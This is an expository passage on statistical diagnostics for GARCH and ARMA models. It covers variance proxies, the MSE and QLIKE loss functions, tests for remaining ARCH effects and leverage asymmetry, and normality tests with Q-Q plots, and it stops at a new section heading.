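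Sjolander (2010) cites five earlier studies in which the ARCH-LM test's false-alarm rate in finite samples was generally below the nominal rate. A rejection is then stronger evidence than the p-value suggests, but the test will also miss some changing variance that a better calibrated version would detect.

### Variance forecasts need a proxy

A forecaster can compare predicted sales with actual sales, but can't directly observe the variance that a GARCH model predicts. If the model predicts a variance of 1.8 for tomorrow's return (the percentage change in price), the forecaster will see only the return itself tomorrow. The forecaster therefore has to score the model against a proxy, an estimate of the variance.

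The simplest proxy is the squared return. If the mean return is zero, r²ₜ = σ²ₜz²ₜ, and because z²ₜ has a mean of 1, the squared return equals the variance on average. But it is a very poor estimate on any one day. With normal innovations and a true variance of 1, the squared return falls below 0.1 on a quarter of days and above 3.8 on one day in twenty.

For a GARCH(1,1) with normal innovations, the share of the variation in squared returns that the true variance explains is

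R² = Var(σ²ₜ)/Var(r²ₜ) = α²/(1 − β² − 2αβ)

With α = 0.10 and β = 0.85, this is 0.01/0.1075, or 9.3%. So a forecaster who knew the exact variance every day would leave more than 90% of the variation unexplained. Torben Andersen and Tim Bollerslev pointed out in 1998 that even a perfect model would do no better. Until then, economists had taken such low figures as evidence that GARCH models forecast badly.

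Prices recorded during the day give better proxies. Realised variance is the sum of the squared returns over short intervals, such as the 78 five-minute intervals in a New York trading day. Another proxy uses the range, which is the day's highest log price minus its lowest. The square of the range is 2.77 times the variance on average, so the forecaster divides by that number. Patton (2004), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, calculates the noise in each proxy for a price that moves continuously with constant variance within the day. The mean squared error of the squared return is 2σ⁴. For realised variance from m intervals it is 2σ⁴/m, and for the adjusted range about 0.41σ⁴. Applied to the GARCH example, these errors give the following results:

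| Proxy | Share of its variation that the true variance explains |
|---|---|
| Squared daily return | 9% |
| Adjusted range | 33% |
| Realised variance, 13 half-hour returns | 57% |
| Realised variance, 78 five-minute returns | 89% |

Real prices jump, and their variance changes during the day, so the later rows are somewhat optimistic. The adjustment for the range also assumes that prices move continuously. Patton notes that many assets don't have reliable prices at such short intervals.

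### Which losses give the right ranking?

A loss is the penalty for a forecast, given the outcome. Write h for the variance forecast and σ̂² for the proxy. Two common losses are

MSE: (σ̂² − h)²

QLIKE: ln h + σ̂²/h

The forecaster averages the loss over the holdout and prefers the model with the lower average. Patton calls a loss robust if its expected value ranks any two forecasts the same way with an unbiased proxy for the variance as with the true variance.

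Both of these losses are robust. The expected MSE loss is the variance of the proxy's noise plus (σ² − h)². The noise raises every model's expected loss by the same amount, so the ranking does not change. The expected QLIKE loss is ln h + σ²/h, which does not depend on the noise and is lowest when h equals σ².

Many other loss functions that seem sensible reward biased variance forecasts. Researchers often worry that a few extreme days will decide a comparison, so they choose a loss that reduces the influence of those days, such as the squared difference between the absolute return and √h. The forecast that minimises this loss on average is the square of the expected absolute return, which for normal returns is 2/π, or 0.64, times the true variance. A model that forecasts 36% too little variance would therefore score better than the correct model. Absolute error is worse, because its best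 forecast is the median of the squared return, only 0.45 times the variance. The squared percentage error (σ̂²/h − 1)² instead rewards forecasts that are too high. Its best forecast is three times the true variance for normal returns, and nine times for t-distributed returns with 5 degrees of freedom.

Patton tested nine loss functions from published comparisons and found that only MSE and QLIKE avoid this distortion. This explains why earlier studies using several loss functions kept ranking different models best. Under Patton's assumptions, using five-minute realised variance as the proxy removes most of the distortion.

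Patton also proves a general condition for a loss to be robust. The part of the loss that involves the forecast must be linear in the proxy, because noise with mean zero averages out of a linear function but not out of a square root or a logarithm. Infinitely many losses meet this condition. MSE is the only one that depends solely on the difference between proxy and forecast, and QLIKE is the only one that depends solely on their ratio (ignoring terms that don't involve the forecast).

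MSE gives more weight to turbulent days than QLIKE does, because it depends on the difference between the forecast and the true variance rather than their ratio. If a forecast is 20% too low, its expected MSE loss exceeds that of the true variance by 0.04 on a day with variance 1 and by 4 on a day with variance 10, so a few turbulent days can outweigh months of calm. Its excess QLIKE loss is 0.027 on both days. A forecast that is 20% too high has an excess QLIKE loss of only 0.016, so QLIKE suits users who are harmed more by underestimating risk than by overestimating it.

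Scoring a holdout by QLIKE with squared returns amounts to calculating the GARCH model's normal log-likelihood on new data. Halunga and Orme (2009), in *First-Order Asymptotic Theory for Parametric Misspecification Tests of GARCH Models*, give this log-likelihood as the average of −½(ln h + ε²/h), ignoring constants. Software maximises it when estimating the coefficients, and AIC and BIC start from its value on the data used for estimation.

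A better proxy also reduces the number of days needed to tell two forecasts apart. In one example, QLIKE is used to compare a forecast that is always 20% too low with one equal to the true variance. With squared returns as the proxy, the daily difference in loss has a mean of 0.027 and a standard deviation of 0.354, so the expected t-statistic reaches 1.96 after about 670 trading days, or more than two and a half years. With ideal five-minute realised variance, the standard deviation is 0.040 and nine days are enough.

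### When two robust losses disagree

A robust loss gives the true variance the best expected score. But forecasters compare imperfect models, which two robust losses can rank differently. Patton's example compares two variance forecasts for IBM's daily returns from 1993 to 2003. One is the average squared return over the last 60 days. The other is RiskMetrics, a method from the financial industry that sets today's variance to 0.94 times yesterday's variance plus 0.06 times yesterday's squared return.

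Over 2,500 days, RiskMetrics had a lower QLIKE loss than the 60-day average. The difference was significant at the 5% level when volatility was measured by realised variance from 65-minute, 15-minute or 5-minute returns, and at the 10% level when it was measured by squared returns. The 60-day average had the lower MSE, but that difference was not significant.

Reschenhofer, Stark and Mangat (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, challenge the practice of using only robust losses, showing that two such losses may even produce completely contradictory rankings. Robustness is therefore not sufficient, but the other losses remain flawed because they can rank a wrong forecast above the true variance. A forecaster with no particular use in mind can report both MSE and QLIKE, and treat a model that wins on only one of them as unproven. If only one is practical, QLIKE is the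 better choice because it is less sensitive to a few turbulent days.

### Does anything beat a GARCH(1,1)?

The best-known comparison of GARCH models is Lunde and Hansen's *A forecast comparison of volatility models* (2005). They compared 330 ARCH-family models on two daily series, the exchange rate between the German mark and the US dollar and the return on IBM shares. They fitted the models to the earlier data and scored them on about 250 later days, using realised variance as a proxy for the true variance. For each series, they tested the null hypothesis that no model forecasts better than a benchmark such as the GARCH(1,1).

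For the exchange rate, they found no evidence that any of the more sophisticated models beat the GARCH(1,1). For IBM, the GARCH(1,1) was clearly inferior to models with a leverage effect, in which a fall in price raises the next day's variance more than an equal rise does. This difference makes sense because a fall in the mark is a rise in the dollar, so there is no obvious reason for one direction to raise variance more than the other.

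The study also compared two tests for the best of many models, White's reality check and Hansen's test of superior predictive ability. The reality check had too little power to distinguish good models from bad ones. Many of the 330 candidates were poor, and Hansen designed the newer test to reduce the loss of power that poor candidates cause.

People often remember the result as "nothing beats a GARCH(1,1)". A blog post, R-bloggers' *Does anything NOT beat the GARCH(1,1)?*, describes it that way for both series, although the GARCH(1,1) was beaten on the IBM series. The post then reports a new comparison on the S&P 500 index of American shares, with 1,500 days of forecasts, and finds that all but a few models beat a GARCH(1,1) with normal innovations.

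However, Lunde and Hansen scored variance forecasts, while the blog post scored forecasts of quantiles, such as the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days. A quantile depends on the shape of the tails as well as on the variance, so a model with fat-tailed innovations can score better without forecasting the variance any better. The post also used a share index, where a leverage effect is likely, and six times as many days. A holdout of 250 days is short for this purpose even with a good proxy, so the failure to find improvements for the exchange rate does not prove that there are none.

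The GARCH(1,1) is a useful benchmark for shares but a doubtful final choice, so an analyst should at least compare it with an asymmetric model.

### Testing the standardised residuals

If a GARCH model is right, its standardised residuals have constant variance and their squares are unpredictable. Analysts usually apply a Ljung-Box test to the standardised residuals and a McLeod-Li or ARCH-LM test to their squares.

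Only the second of these is much help in checking the variance equation. If the model of the mean is right but the forecast standard deviation is wrong, the standardised residual is an unpredictable innovation divided by the wrong number. That number was fixed the day before, so dividing by it cannot make the innovation's sign predictable. The standardised residuals therefore remain uncorrelated, and the model passes the Ljung-Box test on them.

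Software packages have differed in the degrees of freedom they use for the test on the squares. In a 2007 mailing-list thread, *ljung-box tests in arma and garch models* (Miklovic, Graves and Frain), Miklovic reported that two R packages used K degrees of freedom for a statistic summed over K lags, whereas EViews and TSP subtracted the number of GARCH coefficients. Miklovic had found a rule for ARMA residuals in two textbooks but none for squared standardised residuals. Estima, which makes the econometrics package RATS, also tells its users to subtract p + q.

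The choice of degrees of freedom can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a GARCH(1,1) gives a McLeod-Li statistic of 17 over ten lags. At the 5% level, the model passes with 10 degrees of freedom (p = 0.074) but fails with 8 (p = 0.030).

Neither number of degrees of freedom is exactly right. In an ARMA model, estimation makes the residuals uncorrelated with fixed combinations of past innovations, which removes almost exactly one degree of freedom per coefficient. In a GARCH model, estimation instead makes the squared standardised residuals uncorrelated with the percentage change in today's variance that a small change in each coefficient would cause. For the coefficient α in an ARCH(1) model, this quantity is yesterday's squared residual divided by today's variance.

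Suppose ω = α = 0.5. If yesterday's squared residual was 1, today's variance is 1, and the ratio of the squared residual to the variance is also 1. If the squared residual was 9, the variance is 5 and the ratio is 1.8. If it was 100, the ratio is 1.98, and it can never exceed 2. The test measures correlation with past squares, which have no upper limit. Estimation therefore removes only part of this correlation, and only part of a degree of freedom.

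*Residual-based Rank Specification Tests for AR-GARCH type models* (Andreou and Werker, 2013) gives a general formula for the variances of these autocorrelations. The variances depend on the coefficients and on the kurtosis of the innovations, a measure of how fat their tails are. For a GARCH(1,1), the formula implies that estimation lowers the average of the statistic by between 0 and 2. Using K degrees of freedom therefore gives too few false alarms, and subtracting the full p + q from K tends to give too many.

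### The Li-Mak and Lundbergh-Teräsvirta corrections

*On the Squared Residual Autocorrelations in Non-Linear Time Series with Conditional Heteroskedasticity* (Li and Mak, 1994) derives the large-sample distribution of the autocorrelations of the squared residuals when the model's parameters are estimated. Li and Mak's test uses the fitted model to estimate the variances and correlations of these autocorrelations, then weights the autocorrelations accordingly so that the total follows a chi-square distribution with K degrees of freedom.

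For a pure ARCH model with r lags, Andreou and Werker used a simpler version in their simulations. Because estimation mainly affects the first r autocorrelations, the analyst leaves those out, sums the squared autocorrelations from lag r + 1 to lag K, multiplies the sum by T, and uses K − r degrees of freedom.

Lundbergh and Teräsvirta, in *Evaluating GARCH Models*, reach the same correction through a regression. The analyst

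1. calculates the squared standardised residuals and subtracts 1 from each;
2. calculates, for each day, the derivative of the variance with respect to each GARCH coefficient, divided by the variance;
3. regresses the first series on the derivatives and on m lags of the squared standardised residuals;
4. compares T times the R² with a chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom.

In the third step, R² is calculated without first subtracting the mean. Like the original predictors in the Breusch-Godfrey test, the derivatives account for the effect of estimation, so the analyst does not have to adjust the degrees of freedom. Without them, the test becomes an ordinary ARCH-LM test on the standardised residuals. Lundbergh and Teräsvirta show that their test is equivalent to Li and Mak's in large samples. A later version of their paper adds forms of the test that allow for non-normal errors,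 and uses the same framework to test whether the coefficients stay constant over time.

These corrections often make little difference. Andreou and Werker found that the uncorrected test is only slightly too cautious when the innovations have fat tails, as they do in most financial data. In their simulations, the false-alarm rate was generally close to 5% with 1,000 or more observations. An analyst whose software lacks the corrections can use K degrees of freedom and treat a p-value just above 0.05 as a warning.

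Extreme values are a bigger problem. Squaring a residual of 6 gives 36, and one or two such values can dominate the variance of the squares and hide the correlation among the rest. Patrick Burns, whose simulations of the Ljung-Box test appeared above, said in the mailing-list exchange that p-values very close to 1, such as 0.998, were one symptom. He thought the degrees of freedom were rather unimportant by comparison and recommended applying the test to the ranks of the squared residuals.

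Andreou and Werker's results support using ranks. One of their tests replaces each squared residual with a score that depends only on its rank. They simulated series from several GARCH processes, fitted an ARCH(1) to each, and counted how often this and other tests detected the mistake. With normal innovations, the rank test and Li and Mak's test detected it most often. With very skewed or fat-tailed innovations and a highly persistent variance, the rank test detected it far more often, by up to 80 percentage points with 1,000 observations.

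### Falls that matter more than rises

All these tests use squared values, which don't show whether a past shock was positive or negative. A model that treats falls and rises alike can therefore pass even if the two have very different effects on volatility.

Suppose the true variance follows an asymmetric model in which yesterday's squared shock has a coefficient of 0.18 after a fall and 0.02 after a rise, with ω = 0.05 and β = 0.85. An analyst fits a symmetric GARCH(1,1) and gets the average of the two coefficients, α = 0.10. Yesterday's variance was 1 in both models. The last column of the table shows the true variance divided by the model's variance, which equals the average squared standardised residual.

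| Yesterday's shock | True variance today | Symmetric GARCH | Average squared standardised residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2.52 | 1.80 | 1.40 |
| −1 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| +1 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| +3 | 1.08 | 1.80 | 0.60 |

The symmetric model gives a 95% interval of ±2.63 after either a fall or a rise of 3, but the interval should be ±3.11 after the fall and ±2.04 after the rise. An ARCH-LM test does not distinguish the two cases, because the past square is 9 in both. Falls and rises of that size are equally common here, so the squared standardised residual averages (1.40 + 0.60)/2 = 1 over the two, as it would for a correct model. The same is true of shocks of size 1.

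The errors do not cancel perfectly on later days, because the two models' values for the previous day's variance also begin to differ. The resulting autocorrelation in the squares at lag 1 is only about 0.02, and an analyst would need thousands of days of data to detect it.

Robert Engle and Victor Ng published a set of tests for this fault in 1993. Let S be 1 if yesterday's residual was negative and 0 otherwise. The analyst regresses the squared standardised residuals on three variables:

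z²ₜ = b₀ + b₁Sₜ₋₁ + b₂Sₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁ + b₃(1 − Sₜ₋₁)eₜ₋₁ + error

The sign-bias test uses b₁ to detect a difference in variance between days after falls and days after rises. The negative size-bias test uses b₂ to check whether the model underestimates the effect of large falls relative to small ones, and the positive size-bias test uses b₃ to do the same for rises. The joint test compares T times the R² with a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. In the table, the last column decreases steadily as the shock goes from −3 to +3, so both size coefficients would be negative.

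Halunga and Orme found that estimating the mean affects these tests even in large samples, contrary to Engle and Ng's assumption. The problem arises when a test uses the sign of past residuals, because an error in the estimated mean shifts every residual in the same direction. Such a test rejects correct models less often than it should, particularly when the innovations have fat tails. In simulations with 1,000 observations, the negative size-bias test at the 5% level rejected 4% to 5% of correct models with normal innovations, but only 1.5% to 3.2% with t-distributed innovations with 3 degrees of freedom. Tests that use only past squares, including Lundbergh and Teräsvirta's test for remaining ARCH effects, are not affected in large samples.

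Low power is a bigger problem. In one of Halunga and Orme's simulated processes, a fall added about two and a half times as much to the next day's variance as an equal rise. With 1,000 days of data, the negative size-bias test detected this asymmetry only 47% of the time when innovations were normal, and 33% of the time when they were t-distributed with 7 degrees of freedom.

Halunga and Orme propose a version of Engle and Ng's test that detected the asymmetry in 89% and 62% of cases. The original uses only yesterday's fall, but in a GARCH model part of yesterday's variance carries over to today, so earlier falls still matter. The new test adds up past falls, with weights that shrink by a factor of β for each day further back, and divides the total by today's variance. It also corrects for the estimated mean. Like the original, it can reject a correct variance equation if the model of the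 mean is wrong, so Halunga and Orme advise testing the mean first with a method that allows for changing variance.

With a few years of daily data, passing the usual sign-bias test is therefore weak evidence that volatility responds equally to gains and losses of the same size. For shares, where asymmetry is common, it is safer to also fit an asymmetric model and test its extra coefficient directly.

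### An application to Indian shares

Samuel, Chimedza and Sigauke (2023), in *A Comparative Modelling of Essential Characteristics of Volatility*, take the direct approach with an S&P index of Indian shares. Their data are 2,990 daily observations from January 2010 to June 2021, a period that includes the turmoil of the Covid-19 pandemic. They use several extensions of the GARCH model and try different distributions for the innovations. To measure asymmetry they fit a threshold GARCH:

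σ²ₜ = ω + (α + γdₜ₋₁)ε²ₜ₋₁ + βσ²ₜ₋₁

where d is 1 after a negative innovation and 0 otherwise. Good news has an effect of α and bad news an effect of α + γ, so a positive γ is a leverage effect. The example in the table above is this model with α = 0.02 and γ = 0.16. Samuel and colleagues conclude that the Indian market does show a leverage effect, as well as fat tails, skewness and persistent variance. A symmetric GARCH(1,1) with normal innovations would be the wrong model for this index, even if its standardised residuals passed an ARCH-LM test.

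In a series of this length, tests on squared residuals, like the Ljung-Box test, can reject a model for faults too small to matter. With 2,990 observations and five lags, an ARCH-LM test at the 5% level rejects any model whose squared residuals can be predicted from their own lags with an R² above 0.37%. In such cases, Estima suggests looking at the autocorrelation plot to judge whether the model has left much that an analyst could correct.

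## Do residuals need to be normal, and how is that checked?

Residuals need to be normal only when a forecaster uses the normal distribution to turn a standard deviation into a probability, as the usual prediction interval does. If the residuals aren't normal, the error in that interval is largest far out in the tails, where a normal 1-in-1,000 limit can be much too close to the forecast. Point forecasts don't depend on normality. An ARMA forecast sets future innovations to zero, which is right on average if their mean is zero, whatever the shape of their distribution.

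Normality also matters less at longer horizons, because the forecast error is a sum of several innovations, and sums are closer to normal than their parts. The usual measure of how fat a distribution's tails are is kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable after scaling it to mean 0 and variance 1. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, while a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom has a kurtosis of 9, an excess of 6. If the innovations of a random walk are independent draws from that t distribution, the excess kurtosis of the twelve-step forecast error is only 6/12 = 0.5.

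### Estimating a model without normality

Software usually estimates an ARMA model by maximising the likelihood for normal innovations. The estimates still converge to the true coefficients when the innovations are not normal. Hannan first established this result in 1973, and Yao and Brockwell (2006) give a direct proof in *Gaussian maximum likelihood estimation for ARMA models. I. Time series*.

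Stata's *ARMA processes with nonnormal disturbances* (2016) tests the theory on 5,000 simulated series from an ARMA(1,1) with φ = 0.8 and θ = 0.5. The innovations were drawn from a strongly skewed distribution, a chi-square with one degree of freedom, shifted to have mean zero. With 100 observations, a 5% test rejected the true φ 6.9% of the time and the true θ 9.8% of the time. With 10,000 observations, the rates were 4.6% and 4.8%.

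Stata used robust standard errors on the grounds that the default ones assume normality. In long series, this makes little difference to the standard error of φ. In the simulation, the large-sample variance of the φ estimate, multiplied by the series length T, was 0.42, and the ordinary formula (1 − φ²)(1 + φθ)²/(φ + θ)² gives the same number.

For GARCH models, the method is called Gaussian quasi-maximum likelihood. The analyst maximises the normal likelihood even though the innovations may not be normal. This is equivalent to minimising the QLIKE loss on squared residuals, and the expected loss is lowest at the true variance whatever the distribution of the innovations. Francq and Zakoïan (2004) prove in *Maximum likelihood estimation of pure GARCH and ARMA-GARCH processes* that the estimates converge to the true coefficients under mild conditions. But the variance of the estimates is roughly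 proportional to the innovations' kurtosis minus 1, so fat tails make them less precise. The standard errors are twice as large for the t distribution above as for normal innovations. Here the analyst does need robust standard errors. These require a finite fourth moment, as Qi, Xiu and Fan (2010) explain in *Non-Gaussian Quasi Maximum Likelihood Estimation of GARCH Models*, and a t distribution has one only with more than 4 degrees of freedom.

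### Building and reading a Q-Q plot

A quantile-quantile (Q-Q) plot compares the residuals with the values that a normal sample of the same size would typically contain. For a GARCH model, the analyst uses standardised residuals, because changing variance alone can make the raw residuals fat-tailed.

The analyst sorts the n residuals from smallest to largest and gives each a probability. NIST's *Normal Probability Plot* uses (i − 0.3175)/(n + 0.365) for the i-th smallest, except at the ends, where the largest gets 0.5^(1/n) and the smallest gets 1 minus that. The normal quantile for each probability goes on the horizontal axis and the residual on the vertical axis. With five residuals, the points are:

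| Sorted residual | Probability | Normal quantile |
|---|---|---|
| −1.3 | 0.13 | −1.13 |
| −0.6 | 0.31 | −0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 1.4 | 0.87 | 1.13 |

If the residuals are normal, the points lie close to a straight line. Departures at the ends indicate what is wrong:

| Left end | Right end | Shape | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the line | Above the line | S-shape | Heavy tails |
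| Above | Below | S-shape, the other way round | Thin tails |
| Above | Above | Bow | Skewed to the right |
| Below | Below | Bow | Skewed to the left |
| One or two points far off | One or two points far off | Otherwise straight | Outliers |

An S-shaped Q-Q plot can indicate thin or heavy tails, depending on the direction of the S. University College Dublin's *Quantile-Quantile Plots* uses "S shaped" for thin tails, while many analysts use it for heavy ones. Some software also swaps the axes, which reverses every entry in the first four rows.

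Heavy tails can be hard to see except in the most extreme residuals. Among 500 residuals with variance 1, the largest is typically about 3.0 if they are normal and 4.2 if they follow a scaled t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. The two distributions differ much less near the centre.

### Why the ends wander

According to SAS's *The UNIVARIATE Procedure*, departures from the line can be due to chance. This is most likely at the ends, where few residuals fall. In 95% of normal samples of 100, the median lies within about 0.25 of zero, but the largest value ranges from 1.8 to 3.5. A gap of half a unit from the line is therefore little evidence against normality at the ends, but would be very unusual in the middle.

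A confidence band makes this visible, but the common kinds have faults. Weine, McPeek and Abney (2021), in *Application of Equal Local Levels to Improve Q-Q Plot Testing Bands*, point out that if a band has a 5% error rate at each point, the chance that at least one point falls outside it is far higher than 5%. A band based on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test has the right overall error rate but is insensitive in the tails. With 100 residuals, for instance, the 5% Kolmogorov-Smirnov band has no upper limit for the 13 largest, so even a residual of 10 would stay inside.

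Weine and colleagues recommend a band that tests every point at the same level, chosen so that a normal sample has a 5% chance of having any point outside the band. With 1,000 residuals, the level for each point is about 0.1%. They also found that the usual way of standardising, with the sample's own mean and standard deviation, makes the test too lenient. Samples of 100 normal values standardised this way left a 5% band only 0.1% of the time. One reason is that an extreme value raises the standard deviation, which reduces its own standardised value. Using the median and a robust measure of spread brought the rate to 4.3%.

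A Bonferroni limit, set by dividing the 5% error rate by the number of residuals, is a quicker check on extreme residuals. In *Model Diagnostics*, Cryer and Chan fit a moving-average model to changes in the logarithm of monthly oil prices. With 241 observations, the limit is ±3.71, and they conclude that the outliers on the plot are real. For 31 yearly counts of Canadian hares, the extreme points also look suspect on the plot, but none exceeds the limit of ±3.15.

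### The Jarque-Bera test

The Jarque-Bera test combines the skewness S and the kurtosis K of the residuals:

JB = (n/6)[S² + (K − 3)²/4]

A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. In a long normal series, the Jarque-Bera (JB) statistic follows a chi-square distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, so the 5% critical value is 5.99.

Suppose the residuals have a skewness of −0.3 and a kurtosis of 4.2. The bracketed term in the JB formula is then 0.09 + 1.44/4 = 0.45. With 500 residuals, JB is 500/6 × 0.45 = 37.5, and the test firmly rejects normality. With 60 residuals, JB is 4.5, and the test does not reject. The same is true of any sample of fewer than 80 residuals with this skewness and kurtosis.

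The shorter series may be no safer than the longer one, even though it passed the normality test. A t distribution with a kurtosis of 4.2 has 9 degrees of freedom, and its 1-in-1,000 limit lies 3.79 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 3.09 for the normal. If the estimated kurtosis is right, a forecaster who treats the pass as proof of normality will set that limit about 0.7 standard deviations too close to the mean.

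The chi-square critical values are also inaccurate in short series. Würtz and Katzgraber (2005), in *Precise finite-sample quantiles of the Jarque-Bera adjusted Lagrange multiplier test*, simulated ten million normal samples to find the correct ones. The table also shows Urzúa's version of the test, which replaces the large-sample means and variances of the skewness and kurtosis with exact ones.

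| Observations | JB, 5% | JB, 1% | Urzúa, 5% | Urzúa, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 4.59 | 11.74 | 6.68 | 17.54 |
| 100 | 5.43 | 12.49 | 6.32 | 14.72 |
| 500 | 5.86 | 10.78 | 6.05 | 11.27 |
| 10,000 | 5.99 | 9.31 | 6.00 | 9.34 |
| Limit | 5.99 | 9.21 | 5.99 | 9.21 |

With 100 observations, the chi-square values produce too few false alarms at the 5% level and too many at the 1% level. The test statistic's distribution approaches the chi-square slowly because the kurtosis depends on fourth powers. Most short normal samples contain no extreme value and have a kurtosis a little below 3, but a few contain one that makes the kurtosis very large. With 100 observations, Urzúa's version is more accurate at the 5% level but less accurate at the 1% level. Using the simulated values is simpler. For the 60 residuals above, they give a p-value between 5% and 10%, whereas the chi-square distribution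 gives 10.5%.

### Shapiro-Wilk and Anderson-Darling

The Shapiro-Wilk test measures how straight the Q-Q plot is. Its statistic is

W = (Σaᵢe₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ(eᵢ − ē)²

where e₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest residual and the weights aᵢ come from the values expected in a normal sample. W is close to the squared correlation between the two axes of the plot. It is near 1 for normal data, and a low value is evidence against normality. For Cryer and Chan's AR(1) model of 35 colour measurements, W is 0.975 and the p-value 0.61.

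The Anderson-Darling test compares the whole cumulative distribution of the residuals with the normal one, giving extra weight to the tails:

A² = −n − (1/n)Σ(2i − 1)[ln Pᵢ + ln(1 − Pₙ₊₁₋ᵢ)]

Pᵢ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the i-th smallest standardised residual. *Gaussian Boundary Inference in a Hypergeometric Heavy-Tailed Family* (2026) multiplies A² by 1 + 0.75/n + 2.25/n² to correct for small samples, and rejects normality at the 5% level when the result exceeds 0.787.

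The tests can disagree about the same data. In *Distribution Fitting 2* (2009), a set of biological measurements gave p-values of 2.8% for Shapiro-Wilk and 3.7% for Jarque-Bera, but between 12% and 15% for Anderson-Darling.

Which test has the most power depends on how the data depart from normality. Jarque-Bera is good at detecting symmetric heavy tails, the usual problem in financial data. In the simulations of *A goodness-of-fit test based on the empirical characteristic function* (2013), it was among the three best tests for data from a t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, ahead of Shapiro-Wilk and Anderson-Darling. *When Normality Tests Detect Equilibrium Distributions of Finite N-Body Systems* (2025) studied a distribution from physics that differs from the normal mainly in its kurtosis. Jarque-Bera and Shapiro-Wilk detected the difference at least 90% of the time with about 1,000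 observations, while Anderson-Darling needed far more observations to do the same.

Jarque-Bera is weaker in short samples and against other shapes. *On two simple tests for normality with high power* (2010) notes that the test was popular in econometrics despite performing poorly in earlier comparisons. Uniformly distributed data, for example, have a kurtosis of 1.8 and no tails, but 50 such values give a JB statistic of only about 3.

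Evidence on which test is more powerful for skewed data is mixed. *A new goodness of fit test for normal distribution* (2020) found Anderson-Darling more powerful than Jarque-Bera for gamma-distributed data but less powerful for lognormal data. However, the study used an Anderson-Darling critical value of 2.492, which is correct only when the mean and standard deviation are known in advance. If it estimated them from each sample, it understated the power of Anderson-Darling, perhaps by a lot.

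Shapiro-Wilk is a reasonable default for a short series, since it never does very badly in these comparisons. For a long series of returns, where heavy tails are the main concern, Jarque-Bera works about as well and shows whether skewness or kurtosis caused the rejection.

### Is a test necessary?

Authors disagree on how much normality matters. NIST says non-normal residuals violate one of a model's major assumptions, and Cryer and Chan include a Shapiro-Wilk test in their routine checks. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos call normality "useful (but not necessary)" in *Residual diagnostics*. OTexts recommends always checking for it, but only uses a histogram. The histogram in its US consumption example is slightly skewed, and the text notes that this may affect the coverage of the prediction intervals but doesn't test the skew further.

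The disagreement is partly about purpose, since NIST is writing about measurement processes and statistical models in general, whereas Hyndman and Athanasopoulos mainly want forecasts. For ordinary intervals, non-normality can be harmless. R-bloggers' *Non-Gaussian forecasting using fable* (2019) forecasts the monthly turnover of cafés in Victoria, Australia, and gets almost identical intervals with and without the normal assumption. However, this is a single series, and it doesn't show whether limits far out in the tails would also be similar.

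A stronger argument for plots is that the results of normality tests, like those of the Ljung-Box test, depend heavily on the length of the series. For 20,000 residuals with no skewness and a kurtosis of 3.1, JB is 8.3, so the test rejects normality, but under a t distribution with that kurtosis the 1-in-1,000 limit would move only from 3.09 to 3.17. The 60 residuals with a kurtosis of 4.2 passed the test, although their limit would move nine times as far.

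A forecaster who publishes 80% or 95% intervals can therefore rely on a Q-Q plot and treat a normality test as optional. Someone who sets 1-in-1,000 limits has to examine the tails closely, but the test is of limited use there too. Financial returns usually fail it, and the forecaster still has to find a distribution that fits.

### When normality fails

If the standardised residuals have fat tails, MathWorks' guide *Residual diagnostics* suggests using a Student-t distribution for the innovations. The software estimates the degrees of freedom along with the other coefficients. A rough value for the degrees of freedom is 4 + 6/(K − 3), where K is the kurtosis of the residuals. Qi and colleagues cite a kurtosis of 4.6 for the residuals of a GARCH model of monthly S&P 500 returns, which implies about 8 degrees of freedom. A skewed t distribution adds a parameter that allows falls to be more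 extreme than rises.

When the t distribution is correct, it also gives more precise estimates. Samuel and colleagues simulated GARCH series with t innovations and a true α + β of 0.900. With 16,000 observations, the standard error of the estimated sum was 0.017 using a normal likelihood and 0.010 using a t likelihood. Surprisingly, estimates from the correct t likelihood averaged 0.910, further from the true value than the 0.901 from the normal likelihood.

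If the innovations follow neither a normal nor a t distribution, a normal likelihood still gives consistent estimates, but a t likelihood generally does not, even if the software estimates the degrees of freedom. Qi and colleagues show that the resulting forecast standard deviations are all too large or too small by the same factor. They propose fitting the model with a normal likelihood first, using its residuals to estimate the factor, and then refitting with a heavy-tailed likelihood that corrects for it. A simpler safeguard is to check that the standardised residuals from the t model have a variance close to 1.

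After fitting a model with t innovations, the analyst must draw the Q-Q plot with t quantiles. Even if the model is correct, its residuals will form an S against normal quantiles and will fail a Jarque-Bera test if the series is long enough. The analyst also has to multiply the t quantiles by √((ν − 2)/ν), where ν is the degrees of freedom, to give them a variance of 1. Otherwise the points of a correct model would follow a line that is too flat.

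A transformation is often better for skewed data, such as sales or prices that can't fall below zero. The Box-Cox family, (y^λ − 1)/λ, includes the logarithm as the case λ = 0. Suppose a model of log sales forecasts 5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The 95% interval for sales runs from 82 to 267 around a central forecast of 148, so it extends much further above the forecast than below it. The central forecast is the median, and the mean is 4.6% higher, at 155. Transformations do little for tails that are heavy on both sides.

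If the analyst chose λ to make the data look normal, the usual p-values from a normality test on the same transformed data are too high. *Testing Normality of Data Transformed by Maximum Likelihood Box Cox* (2024) simulated 10,000 lognormal data sets at each of twelve sample sizes, from 40 to 1,000, to recalibrate the Shapiro-Wilk and Anderson-Darling tests for this situation.

Sometimes a few events cause all of the non-normality. Adding one residual of 6 to 99 otherwise normal ones raises JB to about 150, and you can't tell from the statistic alone whether the cause is a single outlier or heavy tails. The difference is obvious on the Q-Q plot, because one point is far from the line and the rest lie along it. Cryer and Chan advise investigating what happened in the months with extreme oil-price residuals. OTexts recommends correcting an outlier if it turns out to be a recording error, and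 otherwise reporting results both with and without it.

If the cause was a strike or a change in tax, the analyst can add a variable that equals 1 in that month and 0 in all others. This keeps the event from distorting the coefficients, but it also removes the event from the residuals, which narrows the prediction intervals. If similar events could happen again, those intervals are too narrow, and a heavy-tailed distribution is the better choice.

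## In what order should the checks be run, and what should follow a failure?

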